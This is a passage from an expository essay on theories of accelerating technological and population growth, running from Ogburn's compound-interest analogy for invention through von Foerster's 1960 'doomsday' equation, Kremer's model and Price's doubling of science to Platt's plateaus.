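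In *Social Change*, a 1924 review with the same title as Ogburn's book, the social psychologist Floyd Allport objected to the selection, pointing out that Ogburn gave no list of inventions that only one person had made. Ogburn had already answered this in part by arguing that nobody has reason to reinvent something widely known, so a single inventor does not prove that nobody else could have invented it. But he admitted that he could not explain why people had probably invented the wheel only once. The duplicates show that many inventions were due when they came, but they do not show whether the number falling due each year rises in proportion to the stock of existing inventions.

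Ogburn turned first to prehistory. By the dates accepted at the time, each of the two earliest changes in stone tools that he considered took about 25,000 years. The Aurignacian culture of the later Old Stone Age gave way to the Magdalenian after about 10,000 years, and farming and polished stone reached Europe 5,000 years after that. Archaeologists have since dated the first hand-axes to well over a million years ago, which makes the slow early pace more striking. As with any list of milestones, though, the shrinking intervals could reflect either steady compounding or something faster.

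He then suggested compound interest as a comparison. A saver who leaves the interest in the account earns interest on a growing sum, and people who keep old inventions while adding new ones invent from a growing stock. Ogburn offered this as a standard to compare history with, not as a description of it, and he listed where the two part:

- People lose or discard some inventions, while a bank balance keeps all its interest.
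- Units of money are alike, but the steam engine led to far more new inventions than the turbine did.
- Growth comes in jumps. A fundamental invention sets off many others, and then things settle down until the next one.
- The rate of interest stays fixed, whereas the rate of invention varies with population, contact between peoples and hostility to novelty.

Morgan had also noticed the pauses, and wrote that the most advanced peoples stood still until some great step, such as smelting iron, set them going again. Ogburn thought that adding up all branches of technology might smooth out the jumps, since one branch would advance quickly while another paused. He also noted that steam did not fit his pattern very well, because no quiet period had followed it and another great invention might arrive before one did.

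After so many qualifications, little remains of the comparison with compound interest except that a larger stock of inventions tends to produce more of them. Later readers took away a stronger claim. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, a study of Ogburn's work, calls the exponential growth of invention one of his recurrent and influential findings. In a 1933 government report, Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan drew on patents, discoveries and production figures and wrote of a "phenomenal increase from year to year". *William Fielding Ogburn*, a memorial essay, credits him with tirelessly insisting on verification and numbers. In 1922, however, he had conceded that the growth of material culture might never lend itself to statistics.

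### Hart and Fuller

From the 1930s to the 1950s, the American sociologist Hornell Hart gathered long numerical records of the best that people could do, including the speed of travel, the range of weapons, the efficiency of cutting tools and the length of life. Some of his series went back to prehistory. His "law of cultural acceleration" stated that over the long run people's power to achieve their purposes has grown at an increasing rate.

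Speed shows the appeal and the weakness of this method. For thousands of years nobody travelled faster than a galloping horse, at perhaps 40 miles an hour. Aircraft passed 400 in the 1930s and the speed of sound in 1947, so the growth rate itself certainly rose. But a speed record does not show how most people travelled, and an investigator who chooses which abilities to follow will tend to choose those that improved. Hart also thought that each technology surges and then levels off, and that the long acceleration comes from one surge following another. His law therefore holds only if new surges keep coming, which past speeds cannot guarantee.

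In 1946 the American designer Buckminster Fuller published a chart of the chemical elements by date of discovery, from the Middle Ages to his own day. He took it to show that the acquisition of knowledge was accelerating at an increasing rate. The dates do not support this. By the usual count, chemists knew about 14 elements in 1700, a little over 30 in 1800, nearly 60 in 1850, some 84 in 1900 and 96 in 1946. They found about as many in the second half of the nineteenth century as in the first, but only about half as many in the next 46 years. The growth rate fell from around 1.2 per cent a year before 1850 to 0.3 per cent after 1900.

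Elements are an awkward test of the thesis, because only a limited number occur in nature and chemists had found nearly all of them. The alloys and compounds people make from elements are a better test. Fourteen elements give 91 possible pairs, and 96 give 4,560, so the choice of combinations could grow rapidly even as the discovery of new elements slowed.

Fuller returned to the subject in his 1981 book *Critical Path*, where he estimated the growth of all knowledge. He took what people knew in the year 1 as one unit and estimated that it doubled by about 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1900. On these figures, the doubling time fell from about 1,500 years to 250 and then 150, which means faster than exponential growth. But nobody can count units of knowledge, so the result depends wholly on his guesses at four totals. In a talk published as *Accelerating Acceleration*, he offered as evidence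 the thirty-seven trips he had made around the Earth to lecture and design structures, which he thought earlier generations would have found incredible.

### From stock to growth rate

The thesis needs a rule connecting the size of the stock to the number of additions. Let S be the number of known inventions. If additions are proportional to the stock, then

dS/dt = kS

where k is a constant, and S grows exponentially. This is compound interest, and it is what Engels, Morgan and Korzybski claimed.

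If new inventions combine existing ones, the stock may grow faster than by a fixed percentage a year. S elements can form S(S − 1)/2 different pairs. Ten elements give 45 pairs and 20 give 190, so doubling the stock more than quadruples the pairs. If people turn a fixed share of all pairs into inventions each year, annual additions rise roughly with the square of the stock. The table compares the two rules, both starting with ten elements and 0.45 inventions a year, which is 4.5 per cent of the stock under the first rule and one pair in 100 under the second.

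| Stock | Possible pairs | Additions a year, proportional to stock | Additions a year, proportional to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 780 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 3.6 | 31.6 |

The stock doubles about every 15 years forever under the first rule. Under the second, it doubles after about 11 years, again after another 5, and again after another two and a half, and it becomes infinite shortly after year 21. This curve is essentially the hyperbola. Counting larger combinations makes growth even faster, since 20 elements form over a million combinations of two or more.

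So the usual argument for compounding, taken literally, implies growth faster than exponential. For growth to be merely exponential, the share of pairs that people turn into inventions has to fall as the stock grows. In the example, it must fall from one in 100 at the start to one in 211 at 20 elements and one in 878 at 80. Nobody from Engels to Fuller explained why it should fall at exactly that pace.

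### Useless combinations and lost inventions

Most combinations are useless. A boat and a steam engine make a steamboat, but a boat and a printing press make nothing in particular. For growth to stay exponential, though, the useful share has to decline over time, perhaps because people find the obvious combinations first. If the share is small but fixed, say one pair in 10,000 instead of one in 100, growth starts much more slowly but follows the same kind of faster-than-exponential curve.

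The time it takes to try combinations matters more. If a fixed number of inventors each test a fixed number of ideas a year, yearly additions stop rising once they reach their limit, however many pairs are available, unless there are more inventors or inventing gets easier. Ogburn suggested that both happen. A larger population may supply more ability, and a larger stock of inventions may shorten the time a person of given ability needs to invent something. The population model by Korotayev and colleagues includes the first effect, and with a constant population its technology equation reduces to compound interest.

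A small change to the example also produces Ogburn's jumps. Suppose people try each pair only once, and one pair in 100 works. In a stock of 10, a new element creates 10 untried pairs, which yield a tenth of an invention on average, so a burst of inventing soon dies out. In a stock of 200, a new element creates 200 untried pairs, which yield two inventions on average, and each of those yields at least two more. Inventing can sustain itself once the stock passes 100 elements, because each new element then yields more than one invention on average. Ogburn quoted the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who thought that culture grows very slowly until it passes a "threshold" and then darts forward. A rule of this kind would explain that pattern. An invention such as steam power, which combines with far more than one element in 100, could set off a burst even in a small stock.

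People also lose inventions. Ogburn mentioned Pacific islanders who had reportedly lost the canoe, and he noted that bronze and iron had almost entirely replaced stone tools. He preferred to call the process "selectively cumulative" and warned that writers tend to notice what accumulates and overlook what disappears. Losses need not stop the compounding. If people add 4.5 per cent to the stock of inventions each year and lose 1 per cent, the stock still grows by 3.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 years. Local losses are also less serious for the world as a whole, because people elsewhere usually keep the knowledge. Ogburn thought additions had exceeded losses, but he had no figures for either.

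Allport's review argues that what accumulates is skill and habit, and that "culture" is only a name for it. He imagined engineers, chemists and mechanics sent empty-handed from New York to the Australian bush, and supposed that they could build up a creditable civilization in a few years. He thought the city's machines would soon decay if left to people who had never been taught to use them. Ogburn could accept most of this, since he had located accumulation in the knowledge of how to make things rather than in the things themselves. But it adds a condition to the law, because a stock held in people's heads grows only as fast as they can teach it, and every generation has to learn it again.

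Ogburn worried that people might one day need forty or fifty years to prepare for life. He thought specialization would help, because each person would learn only a narrow part of what is known. But specialization also means that for many possible pairs of inventions, no single person knows both. This is another reason the number of usable pairs may grow more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

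### Demand and delay

The existing stock of inventions limits what people can make but doesn't determine what they choose to make. The sociologist Ernest Burgess made this point before Ogburn's book appeared. In *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916), he observed that two inventions may have much the same technical preconditions, yet people perfect one and never conceive of the other. He thought that demand largely settles the direction of invention. The economist Schmookler went further, arguing that new techniques rarely appear without an existing demand, even if only a latent one. This implies that technology lags behind people's wants as often as society lags behind technology.

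Ogburn's point about necessity still holds, since wanting to fly did not produce an aeroplane until there was a light engine. But this means that k, the constant in the equation, measures how much people want new things and how much they will spend to get them, both of which can change from decade to decade. Godin notes that sociologists, including Hart, were already describing a move from lone inventors to industrial laboratories around 1930. A rise in patents during such a move might come from the larger stock of inventions or from more people being employed to invent.

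Custom, vested interests and habit also keep people from adopting what others have invented. For inventions that reached the market, Ogburn and Gilfillan found a median of 33 years between the first idea and readiness for commerce. If inventions double every 20 years and the delay is always 33 years, those in use will be a bit under a third of the total, but they will also double every 20 years. Their growth would slow only if the delay lengthened. Ogburn gave reasons to expect resistance to change, which he developed into his theory of cultural lag, but a median for one period cannot show whether delays were getting longer.

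### Who counts the inventions

Ogburn knew that any list of inventions by year would favour recent years, because the records are fuller. He regarded American patents as valuable but fragmentary evidence. Patent counts allow a rough test of the compound-interest rule, under which each year's additions should be a constant share of the existing stock. The Patent Office has numbered its patents in one series since 1836, so the total issued by any date since then is easy to find.

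| Year | Patents granted | Already issued since 1836 | New patents as share of those issued | Share if the stock includes 370,000 earlier inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 4,357 | 26,641 | 16.4% | 1.1% |
| 1880 | 12,903 | 223,210 | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| 1900 | 24,644 | 640,166 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| 1920 | 37,060 | 1,326,898 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

If we count only patents, the share falls steeply, and growth was slower than exponential. But inventors in 1836 already had the wheel, the loom, the steam engine and every other earlier invention. If there were 370,000 of these, the share is nearly constant from 1880 onwards, as Ogburn's comparison requires. If there were a million, the share rises throughout, and growth was faster than exponential. Nobody knows how many there were, so the patent counts are compatible with all three conclusions.

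Patents also vary in importance. Patent law covers any new and useful improvement, and Ogburn and Gilfillan themselves wrote that most inventions are slight improvements on an existing device. A patent count gives a better buckle as much weight as the telephone. Weighting inventions by importance would make the result depend on the judgment of the person counting.

### Ever faster, with no last day

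Ogburn therefore expected "much more rapid social changes", if the past is any guide. He added that a formula fitted to history describes only past experience and that extrapolation might prove inaccurate. *The Prediction of Cultural Change*, a 1931 article, describes others' bolder belief that inventions and fashions follow natural laws of their own, so that anyone who knows the curve can predict what comes next.

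He also considered what might end the growth. People's wants might be satisfied, but he thought a writer two thousand years earlier could have said the same, since the ancients also had houses, clothes and transport. Society might be unable to absorb any more, or soil and minerals might run short. He called most of this highly imaginary and gave no date for any of it.

The compound-interest form of the thesis does not single out any date, because an exponential curve has the same shape viewed from any point on it. Hart and Fuller thought the growth rate itself kept rising, but even that need not make the stock of inventions infinite. If the rate rises by the same amount every year, the stock eventually outgrows any exponential but is still finite on every date. The stock becomes infinite by some date only if its growth rate rises fast enough with its size, as it does when people exploit a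 fixed share of all pairs of inventions.

Lowie compared mankind to a man of a hundred who spends eighty-five years in kindergarten and ten in the primary grades, then rushes through the rest of his schooling. This makes the present look like the final rush before something happens. But if change is exponential, a writer a thousand years from now could make the same comparison with the twentieth century in kindergarten.

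## The view that acceleration runs to a finite date

A law of accelerating change implies an end date when growth is more self-reinforcing than compound interest. The percentage growth rate then rises as the quantity grows, and the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

Adams proposed no feedback of this kind, and he arrived at his date of 1921 by choosing where to stop counting. In 1960 three members of an electrical engineering department proposed a feedback, fitted it to two thousand years of data and published a date that has now passed.

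### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, was also a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. All three authors worked at the University of Illinois.

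"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" begins with growth per head, a, which is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that a falls as numbers rise, because animals in a confined space compete for food and make easier prey. This assumption gives the logistic curve, which describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

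Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for people. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with each other. People can talk, so they can form coalitions, and in the end the whole population may act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so growth per head should rise with numbers:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

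Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants that the authors estimated from data. Since the population grows by a times N each year,

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t₀. The left side can reach zero only if N is infinite, so t₀ is the end date, which the authors named "doomsday". Solving for N gives

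N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K stands for (k/a₀)^k. If k is 1, growth per head is proportional to numbers and the curve is the simple hyperbola.

The authors then collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. But the end date had an error of five and a half years either way, so the fit could not pick out a year, let alone a Friday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained the precision to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*: the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and the date was a joke.

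Under this formula, the population's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960. The doubling time is about half the years left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the years left, but its formula gives 0.503.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, writes that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

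The authors also ran the formula backward for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, and puts a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

They defended the forecast by saying that it extended the data by only 4 per cent. That is true in calendar years, but it greatly understates the extrapolation, because they were using data from the slow part of the curve to forecast the fast part. By the formula, the population doubled just under five times between the year 1 and 1960, and would double another five times by 2025 and infinitely many times in the two years after that.

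### The population against the formula

The United Nations' 2024 revision of its population figures allows a direct comparison.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Actual population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
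| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 70% below |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 91% below |

For more than thirty years, the population exceeded the formula's predictions. *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists two follow-ups in *Science*. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". The population reached 5 billion that year, while the formula gave 4.7 billion. It fell below the predicted figure in the mid-1990s, and within another fifteen years the formula was useless.

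The formula fits early populations less well than the 1960 fit suggests. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reports that the population stayed near 200 million for over 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire. The formula gives 95 million for the year 1 and 126 million for the year 500. It cannot represent plateaus or the population loss from the Black Death.

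### When the fit failed

Writers disagree about when the formula stopped working. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues say the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993, halfway to its doomsday date, and Shendruk also dates the failure to the 1990s. In *Hominid evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (2011) wrote that no significant deviation was clearly observable yet.

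Separating population size from growth rate removes most of the disagreement. The next table gives average annual growth in each decade.

| Decade | Growth required by formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–90 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000–10 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010–20 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The population was already 8 per cent above the formula's figure in 1960 and grew faster than the formula predicted for the next decade. In the 1970s the two grew at the same pace. After that the population grew more slowly than predicted, but its total stayed above the formula's until the mid-1990s. A comparison of totals in 1990 would therefore have seemed to support the forecast, even though growth per head had begun to fall two decades earlier.

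The growth rate is a better test of the theory than the population total, because the theory was about growth per head. It held that the growth rate, a, rises whenever the population, N, does. From about 1970, N rose every year while a fell. The predicted and actual totals agreed after that date mostly by luck, because the population's early lead over the prediction offset a widening shortfall in growth.

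Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues test for hyperbolic growth using the inverse of the growth rate, which on a hyperbola falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the end date. In their data the line holds for about 290 years and points to 2026, then the pattern reverses and stays reversed for six decades. They conclude that the doomsday formula is still the best description of the earlier period. The early part of the line deserves some caution because they produced their 206 values by numerically filtering scattered estimates, which may account for some of the smoothness.

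Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, put the change of regime at around 1970. In their equation, growth per head rises or falls exponentially with population, depending on the sign of a constant, K. The best fit has a positive K before 1970 and a negative one afterwards. If the earlier regime had continued, the population in their equation would have become infinite as early as 2053. The equation doesn't explain why K changed sign, but Zaccone and Trachenko suggest rising education as a possible cause.

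### Critics, jokes and the anniversary

*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) is an eleven-page collection of letters in *Science* about the forecast, with a reply from the forecasters. According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues' summary of the early criticism, demographers disliked the exotic prediction, its suspicious simplicity and the lack of a model behind it. Simplicity is hardly a fault in a formula that fits, but the complaint about the missing model is fairer, because the 1960 paper never explains how a bigger coalition lowers deaths or raises births.

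Even if nobody dies, a population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, which around 1960 was roughly 35 a year for every thousand people. The formula requires growth of 3.5 per cent a year by about 1999. To stay on the curve after that, people would have had to have more and more children. Carter makes a similar point with the length of a generation, about 20 years, which sets a rough minimum for the time in which a population can multiply. The formula was therefore bound to fail well before its end date, whatever happened to family size.

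Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite either. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to a warning that a population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble. The paper argued that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". DeGeurin (2026), author of *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, thinks von Foerster was broadly right about food.

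As a remedy, the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to act on births, cutting the birth rate by about half and the average family to slightly more than two children. The paper described this as extraordinarily difficult. It mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families, and expressed regret that people sent into space could not be given a permit to return.

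Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, and the paper looked to governments rather than parents to lower the birth rate. Yet the paper's target has nearly been met. Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960, and a 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a United Nations figure of 2.2 children per woman, compared with about 5 in the late 1960s. Some governments, above all China's, forced the change, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children.

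As the date approached, *Science* returned to the paper in Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (2026). According to Luis Rocha's "Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's 'doomsday' equation" (2026), Birchenall credits the model for its originality and early successes, then describes its failure. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, objects that this takes the forecast too literally. He thinks von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself, and that people should act before the planet's limits imposed a change.

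The text of the 1960 paper supports reading it as a warning better than reading it as an argument against extrapolation. It is full of jokes, and its forecast is explicitly conditional, but it also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up because it always has. Rocha thinks von Foerster was mocking this kind of induction, but the evidence for that is mainly Rocha's memory of their conversations and von Foerster's later work. The paper could work as a warning only if readers took the curve seriously.

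### People make technology, and technology feeds people

The economist Michael Kremer supplied the missing mechanism in 1993, in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". He made two assumptions. The first is that every person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so the growth rate of technology, T, is proportional to the number of people:

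(dT/dt)/T = gN

The second comes from Malthus. Whenever better technology raises output per head above subsistence, people have more surviving children until the gain is gone. Population then grows in step with technology, at c times its rate, where c is a constant:

(dN/dt)/N = c(dT/dt)/T

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dN/dt = cgN², whose solution is a simple hyperbola. Neither assumption alone produces an end date. Korotayev's later model works on the same principle, with a loop between population and productivity.

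Kremer also found a test that does not depend on the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger populations should have had more advanced technology by the time European ships reconnected them, and they did. Around 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence that population size affects technological progress, but there are only five cases, and the places also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

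Falling fertility breaks the second link, because once richer parents have fewer children, better technology raises incomes instead of population. Carter reports one explanation from the demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat, who argued that public pensions remove the need for children as insurance in old age, while the long education a rich society requires makes them expensive. Kremer allowed for such a change by letting population growth decline at high incomes.

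In the first equation, if N stops growing, gN is constant and technology grows at a fixed percentage rate, so progress continues but no longer runs to a finite date. If N shrinks, that rate falls. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, fit the United Nations' central projection, in which population growth drops from about 0.88 per cent a year in 2025 to 0.49 per cent in 2050.

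The link from population to technology also looks weaker than it did. The world has 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so by Kremer's rule technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast, but growth in output per head has not come close to that. Perhaps inventions get harder to find, or perhaps too few of the additional people have had the schooling and equipment to make them.

*1960* (Alexander 2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of a singularity. Alexander says the Industrial Revolution partly made up for the slowdown by replacing people with machines, but society became worse at turning its wealth into researchers. He adds that artificial intelligence might restore the feedback loop if money could buy researchers directly. That feedback would differ from the one in the population data, so a hyperbola fitted to those data cannot predict when it would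 lead to a singularity.

### Evolution and mindsteps

The French philosopher François Meyer argued in *L'accélération évolutive* (1947) that evolution speeds up and that human technology continues this acceleration. In a 1975 article, he and the computer scientist Jacques Vallée argued that population and technology grow hyperbolically over the long run, faster than any exponential.

Von Foerster counted people throughout, but a record that joins the history of life to the history of technology has no single unit for measuring both a new kind of animal and a new kind of engine. The causes of change also differ. Carter observes that the brains of human ancestors grew rapidly until about the time *Homo sapiens* appeared and then stopped at around 1,400 cubic centimetres, while the population began its long expansion. On that evidence, the combined record contains one process that ended and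 a faster one that took over, and the second need not follow the timetable of the first.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins tracked changes in ideas rather than organisms. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983) he defined a mindstep as an irreversible change in how people see their place in the universe. He noticed that the intervals between mindsteps were getting shorter and worked out a formula for them, which put the next three mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the limit of the series in 2053.

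The forecast dates leave 32, 8 and 2 years to the limit, so each step uses up three-quarters of the time remaining. A series with a fixed ratio like this converges on a finite date, unlike Adams's square roots. Extending the series backward gives 1925, 1541 and the year 5. The first two are very close to Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, and Copernicus's book placing the sun at the centre, in 1543. The third is nearly a century and a half too early for Ptolemy, whose astronomy Copernicus replaced.

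Like the population formula, the series fails near its end. After 2051 the steps would come six months before the limit, then about six weeks, then eleven days, and people cannot revise their picture of the universe every few days. The step due in 2021 is already a problem, because no change of outlook on the scale of Copernicus's obviously occurred that year, although the definition is loose enough that a supporter could nominate the James Webb Space Telescope, launched that December.

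Zaccone and Trachenko also arrive at 2053, but they use different data and a different equation, so the agreement is a coincidence.

### The moving end date

An end date also depends on when the forecaster stops collecting data. For this reason, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, consider a reliable estimate almost impossible. They suggest that Charlemagne, using data up to the year 800, would have expected the singularity to be 300 years away, while Napoleon would have expected it to be 30 years away.

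The example comes from the 1960 paper but has been misread. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday *to within* 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could predict it to within about 10. They meant these margins of error around 2026 as evidence that the forecast was improving.

The forecasts improved mainly because the date got closer. Charlemagne was over 1,200 years from the predicted date, Elizabeth about 430, Napoleon about 230 and the authors 67. Each forecast's margin of error is between 13 and 26 per cent of the time remaining. All of the forecasts assume that the curve stays a hyperbola.

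Bellina and colleagues make the deeper objection that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. In the differential equation, a baby adds to the growth of the population from the moment of birth. If the population instead grows in steps of 25 years, with the same rule for growth per head and the same 2.8 billion people in 1960, it reaches about 6 billion in 2010, 10 billion in 2035 and 24 billion in 2060. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Real populations lie between the two versions, since births happen all the time but newborns cannot have children for many years.

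Earlier researchers fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones, one beginning with the origin of the Milky Way and the other with the origin of life, and got end dates of 2029 and 2027. Bellina and colleagues object to the assumption that the same process produces these curves and the population curve. The milestone hyperbolas describe how often events occur, while the population hyperbola describes population size, and the two need different models. They also mention an earlier fit to economic output that reached infinity in 2005, and consider its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence.

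Refitting a failing formula can hide its errors for a while. Carter fitted a hyperbola to United Nations population data up to 2000 and moved the end date to about 2040, so in 2011 he still saw no clear deviation. But his curve gives 8.3 billion people for 2011, when there were 7.1 billion.

Two points determine a simple hyperbola, so the population at the start and end of any decade gives its own end date. The 1960s give 2014, twelve years before the published doomsday. The 1970s give 2029, the 1980s 2040, the 1990s 2063 and the 2010s 2101. The 2025 growth rate gives 2139.

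## The view that acceleration is a passing phase

World population stopped following its hyperbola when families became smaller. In the 1960s several writers expected most other accelerating trends to slow fairly soon as well. They accepted that the pace of change had risen for centuries, but they took the record to be the lower half of an S-curve. Derek de Solla Price argued this for science in 1961 and 1963. The physicist John Platt extended the argument to technology and society in 1965, and in 1969 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted that progress would end altogether.

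### Price and the doubling of science

In 1948 Price was teaching applied mathematics at Raffles College in Singapore, and he kept a full set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* from 1665 to 1850 at home while the college built its library. According to Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, he first noticed the pattern when he saw that the stacks grew exponentially.

Price then counted journals, papers and scientists. Extracts in The Portal Wiki's summary of his 1961 book, *Science Since Babylon*, give a doubling time of about 15 years for journals and a factor of a million since the mid-seventeenth century, which matches 20 doublings in 300 years. Pendlebury recalls in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that by 1963 Price was giving a range of 10 to 15 years, which he called a "fundamental law". The ten-year figure can't hold for the whole period, because doubling every ten years since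 1665 would have multiplied science by about a billion. Price applied that figure to the America of his own day.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, also explained why science should grow this way. Other scientists cite the average paper about once a year, and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so every hundred papers lead to about eight more each year. Each paper becomes less useful with age, but the number of new papers that might cite it rises at about the same rate, so the two effects cancel. Price's explanation adds to the accumulation thesis a measured constant that Ogburn never had.

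Price's best-known remark is that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. A scientist's lifetime covers about three doublings in the number of scientists, after which seven-eighths of the total is new. A 1963 review in The New York Review of Books points out that the remark had been true from the beginning, not just in the 1960s.

### Scientific doomsday

Projecting the growth forward soon gives absurd results. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*), Price wrote that science had grown by five orders of magnitude and could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", and they would cost twice as much money as there was. He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

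The comparison that includes dogs is an exaggeration. According to the review, scientific workers made up about 2 per cent of the American labour force. A hundredfold increase would give two scientists per worker, but only about 40 per cent of Americans were in the labour force, so there would be less than one scientist per person.

When the money runs out depends on how much faster science grows than the economy that pays for it. Platt put American research and development at 3 per cent of national product, a share that can double only about five times before it takes up the whole. According to Ekers, national product doubles every 20 years.

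| Spending on science doubles every | Its share of national product doubles every | Share reaches 100 per cent after |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 12 years | 60 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 15 years | 60 years | 300 years |

With the 15-year doubling that fits the long record, doomsday is three centuries away. Price had reason to expect it sooner because he thought the cost of research rises with the square of the number of scientists. If their number doubles every 15 years, the cost doubles every seven and a half, as in the first row. He also thought the number of good scientists rises only with the square root of the total. Tripling the good ones would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If research starts at 3 per cent of the national product, that is well over twice the entire product.

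Price did not expect any country to get that far. He concluded that the growth curve must bend, and in their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield treat the bend as more important to his argument than the exponential. He believed the bend had already begun. In 1965 he wrote that science in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of its old growth rate since about 1950. He estimated that the passage from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling, so "virtual breakdown" should come 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995. The world total could keep doubling at the usual rate because developing countries were still on the steep part of their curves.

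He was right that growth would slow in the United States. American universities awarded about 9,000 doctorates in all subjects in 1958 and nearly 34,000 in 1973, but the number was almost the same in 1988. Research spending was still only about 3.4 per cent of national product in the early 2020s. After inflation, it had grown six or seven times since 1964, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied it by 64. "Breakdown" was too strong, though, because doctorates rose again to about 55,000 a year by the late 2010s. The forecast for the world has also held up fairly well. Annual output of scientific papers grew by about 4 per cent a year in the 2010s, a rate that would double it in about 17 years, and China supplied much of the increase.

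Few studies of single subjects have found the levelling off that Price predicted. *Revisiting De Solla Price* (Teli and Dutta, 2020) covers 198 articles on the growth of the literature in more than 50 subjects. Only 15 per cent of the growth patterns in them were logistic, the kind that levels off. Another 35 per cent were exponential, and 31 per cent followed no definite pattern. Teli and Dutta count both the logistic and the exponential patterns in Price's favour, so they treat about half of all the patterns as support. Some of the exponential patterns may be S-curves at an early stage, but early data cannot distinguish the two.

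### Platt's plateaus

Platt took up Price's S-curve in "The Step to Man", a 1965 article in *Science* that became the last chapter of a book the following year. He proposed that people were "in the middle of a unique transitional crisis, like adolescence", rather than at the start of endlessly accelerating change. He saw no reason why a society should go on growing for ever, any more than a boy does.

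Platt knew that this kind of forecast had a bad record. Pierre-Simon Laplace and later Albert Michelson had wrongly predicted an end to change in physics. Platt replied that he was not predicting an end to ideas. His limits were physical and economic, and he summed them up by saying that "life is short and the world is small". He gave figures for one field after another, so most of his claims can be checked sixty years later.

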